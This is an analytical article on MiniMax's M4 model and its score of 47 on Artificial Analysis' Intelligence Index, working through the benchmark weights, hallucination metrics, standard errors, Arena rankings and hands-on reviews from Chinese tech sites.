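Private tasks carry 60% of the index's weight. Companies can't download these tasks and train on them, as they could with SWE-bench Verified. But Artificial Analysis has to send the tasks to MiniMax's servers to test M4, because nobody else hosts the model. In principle, MiniMax could pick them out of its traffic and use them to train M4.1, as could any company with a closed model. Nothing suggests that MiniMax does this.

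Run-to-run variation has only a small effect on the total. Its standard error would be at most about 0.9 points, which is the figure for a model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose ratings don't fit the calculation. A one-point gap between two models therefore means very little, but M4's 28-point gain over M3 is far too large to be luck.

### What makes up M4's 47

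IT之家 gives M4's scores on three of the nine benchmarks, all coding or terminal tests: 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 33% on FrontierCode-AA 2.0. It gives no scores for the other six, but the weights show how M4 did on them as a group.

The three known scores contribute 5.6, 6.45 and 4.95 points, or 17 in total. The other 30 points must come from the remaining six benchmarks, which carry 60% of the weight. M4 therefore averages about 50 out of 100 on those six (between 49 and 51, allowing for rounding), compared with 42.5 on the three known benchmarks.

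Some of the benchmarks are harder to score well on than others, so M4's higher average outside coding doesn't mean that it is better at office work than at coding. M4's results may follow the same pattern as those of another model, Mistral Large 4, which scored 41 for knowledge work and 32 in the general category, but only 19 for coding and 13 for science in Raschka's category breakdown.

The improvement over M3 is easier to interpret because both models took the same tests. The two terminal benchmarks, on which M3 scored close to zero, account for about 12 of the 28 points that M4 gained. The gain is still broad, since the average on the other seven nearly doubled, from about 25 to about 47.

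### How two different models can get the same total

Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 47, but the two models have different strengths in coding. M4 leads by 8 points on FrontierCode-AA, and Kimi leads by 12 points on Terminal-Bench. With the index's weights, the two gaps cancel out:

- FrontierCode-AA: 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 points to M4
- Terminal-Bench: 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 points to Kimi

Each model gets 10.55 points from coding. Since their totals are also equal, their combined scores on the other 75% of the index must be about equal too, although those scores could include further gaps that cancel out.

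The result depends on how the index weights its benchmarks. If Artificial Analysis gave each of the two coding benchmarks 12.5%, Kimi would gain half a point relative to M4, which could put it a point ahead after rounding. For a customer who mostly needs one kind of work, the benchmark closest to that work is a better guide than the total.

### Office work

**AA-Briefcase** tests models on long, realistic business projects that require files such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. In an invented example, a model might receive a retailer's sales records, leases and internal emails, and have to write a memo on which shops to close, with a supporting spreadsheet. A good answer would get the figures right, notice that one lease can't be ended early, and set all this out so that a manager can follow it.

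Artificial Analysis rates the results with Elo, a system originally from chess, in which a model gains points by beating others in head-to-head comparisons. The rating combines success against a marking scheme with the quality of analysis and presentation. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. It also freezes the ratings it uses for the total so that M4's total of 47 doesn't change when new models join the comparisons.

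A large difference on AA-Briefcase makes only a small difference to the index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead wins about 63% of comparisons, but the lead adds only 0.7 points to its index score. The AA-Briefcase rating itself combines a gain and a loss, because Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

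**AutomationBench-AA** is based on a benchmark from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. The model works in simulated versions of such applications and gets credit for each objective it completes. For example, it might have to find a customer's order, issue a refund, record it in the support system and tell the account manager. A model that forgets the last step would score 75%. But a model that breaks one of the task's rules, such as a ban on refunding more than $500 without approval, scores zero.

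Chinese models can do well on this test. In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62%, behind GPT-6 Astra (69%) and Grok 4.6 (67%) but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (60%). The test makes up 5% of the index, so the nine-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol adds less than half a point to the difference between their index scores.

**GDP.pdf**, from the data company Surge AI, tests models on questions about long professional documents in ten fields. One question might be whether a loan agreement allows a borrower to pay a dividend, when the rule is in one clause, the financial limit in another and an exception in an appendix. An answer gets credit only if it meets every requirement in the marking scheme. If each question had ten requirements and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would pass about 35% of the questions.

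The documents total 4,592 pages, according to Artificial Analysis, or about 46 pages per question, a small fraction of what M4's context window holds. A good score would show that M4 reads ordinary business documents carefully, but it would be little evidence that the model can use the whole window.

### Expert questions and physics

**HLE-Diamond** is a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The model gets one attempt at each question, without tools. A second language model checks whether the answer matches the correct one, so that equivalent answers such as "0.5" and "one half" both count. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, 272 of the questions include an image. M4 can process the images, but a text-only model such as M2 has to answer without them.

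**CritPt v2** tests research-level physics. The index uses the 40 hardest of its 70 problems, each of which has several parts. A problem might ask for the energy levels of a particle in an unusual force field, as a formula or as a Python function that calculates them. The model can run code to check its algebra numerically, but it has no internet access, so it can't look up a published solution. A formula is also almost impossible to guess, unlike the answer to a multiple-choice question.

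CritPt has so few problems that each one is worth a quarter of a point on the whole index, as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond. If M4.1 reliably solved four more CritPt problems, it would gain a full point.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The model can't search the web, so it has to answer from memory or admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

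- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer. The rest are those it declines or gets partly right.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining costs nothing.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because the 10 wrong answers are divided by the 40 questions it got wrong or declined rather than by all 100.

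The leading models differ much more in hallucination rate than in accuracy. Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

A model with a low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate must therefore be about 69%, higher than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. With its hallucination rate of 11%, that implies that it gets about 59% of questions right and only about 5% wrong. When Carbon doesn't have the right answer, it is much more likely than Fable 5.1 to decline to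 answer.

IT之家's report doesn't include M4's hallucination rate, and MiniMax's earlier models give little basis for estimating it. M2.5's rate was 88%, M2.7's was 34% when Artificial Analysis measured it in March, and M3's was 16%. M2.7 improved on M2.5 entirely by guessing less. M3's accuracy was only 15.0%, according to Artificial Analysis. These figures come from the benchmark's first version, which had easier questions.

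M4's accuracy is probably well above M3's because it is a much larger model, but its hallucination rate could have moved in either direction. Artificial Analysis found that when Moonshot replaced Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3 in July, accuracy rose from 33% to 46%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%, meaning K3 was more likely to guess when it couldn't answer correctly.

M4's total can't show how readily it guesses, because the hallucination rate has a weight of only 5%. The difference between Argon's 4% and Astra's 59% changes the index score by 2.75 points. M4 could guess as rarely as Argon or as often as Astra and still score 47, with slightly different results on the other components.

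The scoring also rewards models for declining to answer. A model that refused all 3,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero and would get 5 of the benchmark's 15 points. With the current weights, M3's June results would earn only about 5.7 points, and Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4. The net score is a better guide for people who want factual answers from a model without web search. Both figures matter less for agentic tasks in which M4 can look things up.

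Models could also have learned the answers to the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. The firm checked for this when it introduced version 1.1 in October and found no sign of it. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

*Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that MiniMax's M2 scored 61 on the version of the index in use in October 2025. M4's score of 47 is lower, although M4 is a far better model.

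*MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) noted that M2's score of 61 was a record for an open model at the time. GPT-5 scored 69 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63. The tests were becoming too easy to separate the best models, so Artificial Analysis dropped three of them for version 4.0: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions). The highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, M2.5 scored 42, despite being two releases newer than M2.

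The index's tests have since changed completely. In June, version 4.1 gave the most weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, and 14% to a simulation of a bank's customer service, according to Artificial Analysis. The index no longer includes either test. Four of the current benchmarks are related to ones in the June version, but Artificial Analysis has replaced or revised the questions in all four. M4's and M2's totals therefore measure different things, even though both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

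There is no simple way to convert scores between versions of the index, because new tests don't lower every score equally. The June update, for example, lowered M3's score more than GPT-5.5's. The safest way to compare M2 with M4 is through models scored on the same version. M3 scored 13 points more than M2.5 in the first half of 2026, and M4 now scores 28 points more than M3. On the current tests, M2 would almost certainly score below M3's 19.

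Smaller updates to the index usually change scores much less. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the language model that checks answers on some benchmarks. It reported that most totals moved by less than a point, though Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. M4 leads M3.1-Flash by 18 points. M3.1-Flash's score of 29 comes from version 5.0.1, but the update is very unlikely to explain the gap, because M3 scored 19 on both 5.0.1 and 5.0.2.

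## M4 on coding and terminal tests

M4 scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but higher on FrontierCode-AA 2.0. Artificial Analysis ran both tests and Terminal-Bench-Science on M4 at maximum effort, with three attempts at each task.

| Test | M4 | Other Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% (both on version 4.0) |
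| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33% | GLM-5.4 28%, Qwen4-Max 26%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25% | Claude Fable 5.2 48.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 43% | GLM-5.3 8.1%, Kimi K3 7.1% (older models, in August) | GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 40% |

On 5 December, IT之家 reported M4's scores and, for the first two tests, those of its Chinese rivals. Most of the US scores are close but not exact matches, because they come from a slightly different version or a different harness.

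### Terminal-Bench 4.1

In an invented example of a Terminal-Bench task, a radio station's archive program has stopped converting old recordings. The model has to find the fault, repair the program, convert 300 files and put them in a specified folder. Tests then check that every file is there and plays at the right volume. The model passes only if all the checks succeed, and it gets no credit for elegant code.

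The 66 tasks cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. This version of Terminal-Bench drops eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Two had become too easy, two provoked refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also repairs 19 tasks and gives each task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their output limit. M4 may have failed some tasks by exceeding its output limit, since a model at maximum effort writes a lot, but this is a guess.

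Artificial Analysis uses a harness called mini-SWE-agent, which replaced Terminus 2 in September, according to the newsletter The Code. The harness is minimal and works the same way for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but a model may do better in a tool its maker designed for it, such as MiniMax Code for M4.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi first with 67.2%, ahead of two US models, Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (64.1%). Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are not in the top three, so if Artificial Analysis ran them on version 4.0, they scored no higher than Astra.

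Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 and changes only the programs that check the results. Terminal-Bench's numbering rules call for regrading old runs after this kind of change rather than repeating them. Kimi's score rose from 67.2% to 68%, a difference of one or two of its 198 attempts. If the US models' scores moved as little, M4 is about 9 points behind Carbon and 8 behind Astra.

M4 would have done well against the US models from three months earlier. When Artificial Analysis adopted version 4.0 in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%.

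The test provides little evidence about MiniMax's claim that M4 can work for a whole day. Artificial Analysis limits models to 500 steps, far fewer than the 4,000 or more tool calls M4 made in the browser demonstration.

### FrontierCode-AA 2.0

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, tests whether the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into it, would merge a model's change, meaning add it to the project. Cognition doesn't think it's enough for code to work. *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers wouldn't accept.

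In each task, the model works alone in an isolated environment on one reported issue in a real project. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the previous version by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the change is checked with hidden tests and a marking scheme written by maintainers. The scheme covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the code is clean and follows the project's conventions.

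Suppose a mapping library draws flights from Tokyo to Los Angeles the wrong way round the globe. One model copies 80 lines of code into the drawing function and edits the copy. Another finds the shared function that calculates distances and corrects four lines. Both changes fix the map and pass the tests. But a maintainer could well reject the first, because anyone who later updates the original 80 lines will have to remember to update the copy too.

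On each of the 132 tasks, a change that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology. So if the language model acting as judge wrongly fails a good change on one of these checks, the model being tested loses all its marks for that attempt.

Even Fable 5.2 scores only 48.8% in MiniMax's launch table, so a team using any of these models on difficult issues would still need to review the model's changes carefully.

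### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same approach to research. Its 70 tasks come from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, and include simulations, proofs, image reconstruction and sensor calibration. For example, a model might get a year of brightness readings from a telescope with a faulty sensor. It would have to correct the readings, find the regular dips caused by a planet and save the planet's orbital period to a file. A test might accept any answer within 0.1% of the right one. M4 passed 43% of its 210 attempts.

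Researchers submitted 920 task proposals, and reviewers accepted only those that were scientifically sound, objectively checkable and hard for the best models of the time. In the first results, which Terminal-Bench's team published in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, and the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 8.1%.

M4's 43% looks very strong beside those scores, partly because the choice of tasks put Opus 5 at a disadvantage. The team calibrated the tasks against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was unlikely to include tasks that those two models found easy. Newer models didn't have this disadvantage.

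Newer US models are a better comparison. The *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. M4 is about 20 points behind Opus 5.5 and roughly level with Fable 5.1, which scored 40%. The US models ran in their makers' own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, which may explain some of M4's deficit but is unlikely to explain all 20 points. Fable 5.1 ran in the same tool as Opus 5.5 and still scored 23 points lower.

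The 23-point gap between those two Claude models is surprising, since Anthropic described them as equally capable on most work. A model's score on this test alone, including M4's 43%, is therefore a poor guide to its general ability.

### Which gaps exceed chance

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would average in the long run:

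standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a pass rate p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). M4 passed 56% of 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.1, so its standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 198), or 3.5 percentage points. With 210 attempts per model, the same formula reproduces the margins on Snorkel AI's science leaderboard, which are 3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, 3.3 for Opus 5.5 and 3.4 for Fable 5.1.

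But three attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. A model that can't handle a certain file format will probably fail all three attempts at a task that uses it. In the extreme case, a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others. The repeats then add no information, so n is 66 rather than 198, and M4's standard error is 6.1 points.

Counting attempts gives an upper limit on how much the score would vary if Artificial Analysis reran the same tasks. Counting tasks gives a cautious estimate of how much it would vary with a new set of similar tasks, which matters more to people who want to use the model for their own work.

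The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in 20.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Standard error, counting attempts | Standard error, counting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1: Kimi K3.1 Pro over M4 | 12 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0: M4 over GLM-5.4 | 5 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
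| FrontierCode-AA 2.0: M4 over Qwen4-Max | 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0: M4 over Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0: Fable 5.2 over M4 | 15.8 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: Opus 5.5 over M4 | 20.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |

The two US leads are more than twice the standard error by either count, so chance probably doesn't explain them. M4's lead over GLM-5.4 falls short of that threshold by either count, so M4 may be the best Chinese model on FrontierCode-AA, but GLM-5.4 could easily be as good.

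Kimi led M4 on Terminal-Bench and trailed it on FrontierCode-AA. Each gap is about 2.5 standard errors if the standard error is based on the number of attempts, and about 1.4 if it is based on the number of tasks. If Artificial Analysis repeated both tests with the same tasks, each model would very probably win the same test again. With new tasks, the same results would be likely but much less certain.

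These standard errors are probably too large. FrontierCode-AA seems to give partial marks to changes that pass the blocking checks, and partial marks vary less than all-or-nothing results with the same average. The models also took the same tasks, but the formula treats their results as unrelated, as if each model had drawn its own tasks and one might have got an easier set.

A simplified example with one attempt per task shows how much the shared tasks can matter. Suppose M4 solves 37 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks (56%) and Kimi solves 45 (68%). Only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the gap:

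- If the two models' successes are unrelated, Kimi alone solves about 20 tasks and M4 alone about 12. The standard error of the gap is 8.4 points, as in the table.
- If Kimi alone solves 10 and M4 alone solves 2, the standard error falls to 5.0 points. The gap is still 12 points, but it is now 2.4 standard errors.

Hard tasks tend to be hard for every model, so the truth is probably between these two cases. Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench and M4's lead on FrontierCode-AA are therefore somewhat more secure than they appear in the table. Artificial Analysis could use the results for each task to calculate precisely how secure each lead is.

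### Why Kimi wins one test and M4 the other

The difference seems to come more from Kimi's results than from M4's. Kimi beats every US model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but gets about half of Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode-AA. M4's results are more even, with 86% of Carbon's score on Terminal-Bench and 68% of Fable 5.2's on FrontierCode-AA.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests reward different things. Terminal-Bench checks only the final result, so a model can try one method after another and leave a mess behind. FrontierCode-AA penalises the mess, and a model has to understand other people's code, change as little as necessary and follow the project's conventions. Kimi may be better at reaching a working result by whatever means, while M4 may be better at fitting its work into an existing project.

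This explanation is an inference from the scoring rules, and the scores alone can't confirm it. Raschka similarly warns that a gap between two models on the Intelligence Index doesn't show which difference in design or training caused it. Kimi's failures on FrontierCode-AA would be better evidence. If the explanation is right, many of Kimi's code changes should pass the hidden tests but fail on quality.

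Another possibility is that Kimi benefited more from public material. Anyone can read the Terminal-Bench tasks, while those in FrontierCode-AA are private. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* says Terminal-Bench's site marks its data with a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the data and leave it out of training if they choose to. Nothing indicates that Moonshot trained Kimi on the tasks. Terminal-Bench's developers plan to keep adding tasks, and this explanation would become more plausible if Kimi's lead shrank sharply on the new ones.

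M4's reduced cybersecurity abilities could also have made it fail some of the security tasks, but probably not enough to explain why it scored 12 points below Kimi. That gap equals eight tasks, and the seven subject areas average only about nine tasks each. For security tasks alone to account for it, M4 would have had to fail nearly all of them while Kimi passed them.

*开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, says that M4 is widely recognised as strong at front-end code, the part of a program that users see, and can compete with Opus 5.5 there. It describes M4 as weaker at back-end code, which runs on servers and handles data. This fits the Terminal-Bench result, since that test involves little screen design. But the report cites no test of either skill, and none of these three benchmarks scores them separately.

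Other independent coding results are still scarce. 有机大橘子 reported on 6 December that Arena ranked M4 first among open models for both coding and agentic work. A run on SWE-rebench, where M2.5 fell well behind Claude Opus 4.6, would be particularly useful.

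## Preference rankings and hands-on reviews

有机大橘子 reports that M4 leads the open models on the code and agent boards of Arena, a website where people try out and compare AI models, but gives no ratings, margins of error or vote counts. Arena's web-development board is a preference ranking, built from people's choices between two models' outputs, while its agent board uses a different method.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

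Voters on the web-development board don't know which two models they are comparing. They also see applications with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model whose pages often break will lose votes.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with a method called Bradley–Terry. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

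P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

On 19 June, Arena (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,654 and MiniMax's M3 at 1,505. With that 149-point difference, Fable 5 should win about 70% of their comparisons (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−149 ÷ 400))) and M3 about 30%.

A program adjusts all the ratings together until they make the recorded votes as likely as possible. This method can rank two models even if voters never compared them directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, it predicts that A would beat C about 84% of the time. The site released the code as *Arena-Rank* under its former name, LMArena. The code also calculates a 95% interval for each rating.

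The width of that interval depends mostly on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, a win rate over 1,625 votes has a margin of about ±2.4 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a margin of about ±17. Arena listed a margin of ±17 for a model with 1,625 votes in February 2026. MiniMax's highest-ranked model on the board at the time had 8,867 votes and a margin of ±8. It ranked 12th, but Arena listed its possible range as 11th to 17th.

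A model that is a few days old also has far fewer comparisons than its rivals, which can make its Bradley–Terry ranking inaccurate. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems, in which researchers calculated rankings from some of the votes and checked them against the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons.

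### M4 on the code board

M4 could well have had a rating by 6 December, three days after its release. Claude Opus 5.5 joined the web-development board one day after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Any such rating would be rough. Users cast about 38,000 votes on the board between 5 and 19 June, when it had up to 90 models. Each vote involves two models, so the average model received about 850 votes. At that rate, M4 would have about 180 votes after three days and a margin of about ±50 points, which is close to the 51-point gap between 6th and 14th place in February. The margin would be narrower if Arena showed M4 to users more often than older models.

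M3's Arena rating fell from 1,528 on 5 June, soon after its launch, to 1,505 two weeks later. Other models' ratings moved much less, with Qwen3.7-Max losing 7 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro gaining 5. During those two weeks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 joined the leaderboard at 1,593, well above M3. M4's lead over other open models could disappear just as quickly.

Arena labelled M3 "Proprietary" on both dates. If it labels M4 the same way until MiniMax publishes the weights, Arena's list of open models won't include M4, and the first-place ranking must come from the reviewer's own comparison.

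It is also unclear which code board the claim refers to. Arena added a full-stack board in July, which tests whole applications, including their server-side code. The older board covers front-end work, where 快科技 considers M4 strongest. A model can rate well on front-end work and still do badly at other kinds of coding. M3's front-end rating on 5 June implied that it would win about 44% of votes against Claude Opus 4.7, but it passed only 2% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

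### M4 on the agent board

People bring their own jobs to Arena's Agent Mode, such as debugging a program or researching a topic. Arena assigns a model at random and records how the session goes, as Arena explains in its account of the method. The coding index currently combines four signals:

- **Task completion:** whether the model finished the job.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more of one or the other.
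- **Steerability:** how well the model follows the user's instructions and corrections.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely its terminal commands fail through its own mistakes.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's results with the average across all models. If 62% of a model's sessions succeed and the average is 55%, the model's effect is +7 percentage points. Arena assigns models at random, so a model can't score higher just because users choose it for easier jobs.

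Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, 11 days before M4's release, covers 69 entries and more than a million sessions. Some models have several entries, one for each effort setting.

| Rank | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Neon (preliminary) | 1,327 |
| 6 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 |
| 11 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,258 |
| 21 | Qwen4-Max | below 1,229 |
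| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | below 1,229 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top 15 places. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which M4 would have to beat to lead the open models, was 24th. If the order has changed little since then, M4 could be first among open models and still rank below 20th overall.

The expected-win formula doesn't apply to the index numbers, which look like the code board's ratings but don't come from head-to-head votes. The index also measures more than task completion. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first. Most of Fable's lead over Opus 5.5 therefore came from the other three signals.

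M3's early results on this board are a poor baseline for M4 because Arena has since changed the scoring. Steerability used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed that in September, revised the terminal signal in October and introduced a new overall index in November.

### Who tested M4 by hand

Three reviews describe hands-on tests in some detail. Two are from the Chinese technology sites 爱范儿 and 智东西 (Zhidx), which had access to M4 before its public release. Zhidx published its results in *重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗* (2026). 有机大橘子 wrote the third review.

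| Reviewer | Tasks | Rivals given the same or a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| 爱范儿, 3 December | 3D scenes, games, a copy of a desktop system, slides, a market report, photo editing, a virtual stadium | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (photos), an unnamed Chinese model (stadium) |
| 智东西, 5 December | Video made from code, a travel site, a financial dashboard, a shared whiteboard, a 3D office | None |
| 有机大橘子, 6 December | A ski game, a podcast's website, a small drawing task | OpenAI's Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (game), Gemini 4 Neon (website) |

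Early access is a reason for some caution, because a company can choose reviewers who are likely to be favourable, and reviewers may want to keep their access for the next model. 爱范儿 reported weaknesses, whereas 智东西 reported almost none.

爱范儿 borrowed many of its ideas from demonstrations already popular with developers abroad, but wrote its own prompts. This makes it less likely that M4 was repeating a memorised answer, although code for similar scenes may have been in its training data. The site ran M4 in OpenAI's Codex and in Antigravity as well as in MiniMax Code, so the results don't all depend on MiniMax's own harness.

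The small number of runs is a larger problem. 爱范儿 tested five large 3D scenes in a row and was happy with all of them. A model that produces a good scene only 55% of the time would still manage this about one time in 20, so the results are compatible with anything from a fairly unreliable model to a near-perfect one. Comparing two models takes even more runs. If one model wins 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to put that result two standard errors above a tie. Arena can collect that many, unlike a reviewer who tests a single ski game.

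Still, fixed benchmarks barely cover this kind of work. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index requires a model to create a game or a 3D scene.

### Websites, games and 3D scenes

爱范儿's 3D scenes used Three.js, a code library for 3D graphics in a browser. In one, a flying taxi in New York had to drift around corners on the road and take off vertically. The two kinds of movement need separate physics, and a mistake in either could send the taxi through a wall. M4's version worked the first time. 爱范儿 also praised a steam train for which M4 had generated the sound effects, and a race between 50 glass marbles that collided with one another and with moving obstacles.

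The most informative test had two rounds. M4 first built a copy of Apple's macOS desktop in a browser, with working apps for notes, files and music. The reviewer then asked it to add a web browser and reported that dragging the music player's progress bar cut off the sound. M4 traced the fault to the way the program reconnected its audio components, and fixed it without breaking other features. This test was closer to ordinary software work than generating a single impressive scene, because M4 had to change code that already worked.

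People were M4's weak point. Scenes with human figures looked less finished than the others, and the faces lacked detail.

爱范儿 concluded that M4 matches GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5 on front-end code, but it doesn't describe giving those models the same prompts. 有机大橘子 compared M4 with rivals on a ski game and ranked it above Sol, one of OpenAI's GPT models, but below Opus 5.5. The two reviewers disagree about Opus 5.5, and one game is too little evidence to show which is right.

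有机大橘子 placed M4's visual taste far above that of DeepSeek's Flash model and well above Sol's, but clearly below that of Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable. For the podcast's website, Neon designed an animated vinyl record that matched the podcast's logo, and the podcast adopted it. M4's later version had a similar style but was showier, with an animated sunrise. The podcast had already chosen Neon's design, so its choice didn't involve a comparison with M4's.

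M4 was showy on the drawing task too. Given a very simple request, it produced an elaborate animation and an orange with its own lighting effects. If Arena's voters like showy output, M4's rating on the web-development board could overstate how useful its pages are to people who need something plain, such as a booking form.

智东西 was also impressed by M4's visual work. It asked M4 for a video that zooms from the human body down to atoms, and for a travel site about the Chinese island of Hainan. M4 chose and organised the site's information itself, and the reviewer praised the colours and layout. However, the review didn't test other models on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether M4 did better than they would have.

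The article also describes comparisons by users, including one in which M4 animated the making of a gingerbread man while "Opus 5.6" produced only a few lumps of dough. The version name is probably a mistake, since MiniMax's Ryan Lee was still using Opus 5.5 as his point of comparison that day. Because it is unclear which model M4 was compared with, the result is not reliable evidence of how M4 compares with Anthropic's models.

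All three reviews agree that M4 is very good at visual front-end work. That makes the claim about Arena's code board more believable, at least if the claim refers to the front-end board.

### Office work and data

爱范儿 gave M4 a fictional manufacturer's quarterly report and asked for a seven-page PowerPoint file for the board. M4 checked the spreadsheet formulas, drew accurate charts and reopened the finished file to repair it. The reviewer thought the slides needed only small changes before use. M4 also wrote an investment report of more than 4,000 characters on folding phones, which had to distinguish shipments from phones that customers had activated. The reviewer found the report's reasoning about costs complete and said it covered easily missed risks, such as the price of replacing a screen after the warranty ends.

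The site rated M4 the best Chinese model for this kind of intellectual work. It considered M4 as good as current GPT models and the previous generation of Claude Opus on some tasks, given well-tuned tools. It placed M4 somewhat behind Gemini 4 Argon and Neon. Both reviews that compare M4 with Neon put Neon ahead, though one judged intellectual work and the other taste.

For its financial test, 智东西 asked M4 for a dashboard of Warren Buffett's investment career. M4 had to find the data online, choose suitable charts and make them interactive. 智东西 reported that the information suited the theme and the charts worked, but didn't mention checking the figures against the accounts of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. A dashboard with a wrong purchase price could look just as professional, so this was a better test of design than of financial analysis.

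In the whiteboard test, users could edit objects and leave comments, but the review similarly leaves out what happened when two people changed the same object at once. Handling simultaneous edits is one of the hardest parts of building such a program.

### Computer use and a long project

The Lightroom job is the main outside evidence on M4's ability to operate a computer, one of the strengths MiniMax claims for it. M4 took 16 minutes, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 40 when 爱范儿 gave it the same number of photographs two weeks earlier. DeepSeek's model edited the photographs one at a time, whereas M4 switched to a batch, so M4 probably finished sooner more because of a better plan than because of faster clicking. But V4.1 Flash is a cheap model that scored 1,127 on Arena's coding index, far below the leaders, so the test doesn't show how M4 compares with Claude or GPT.

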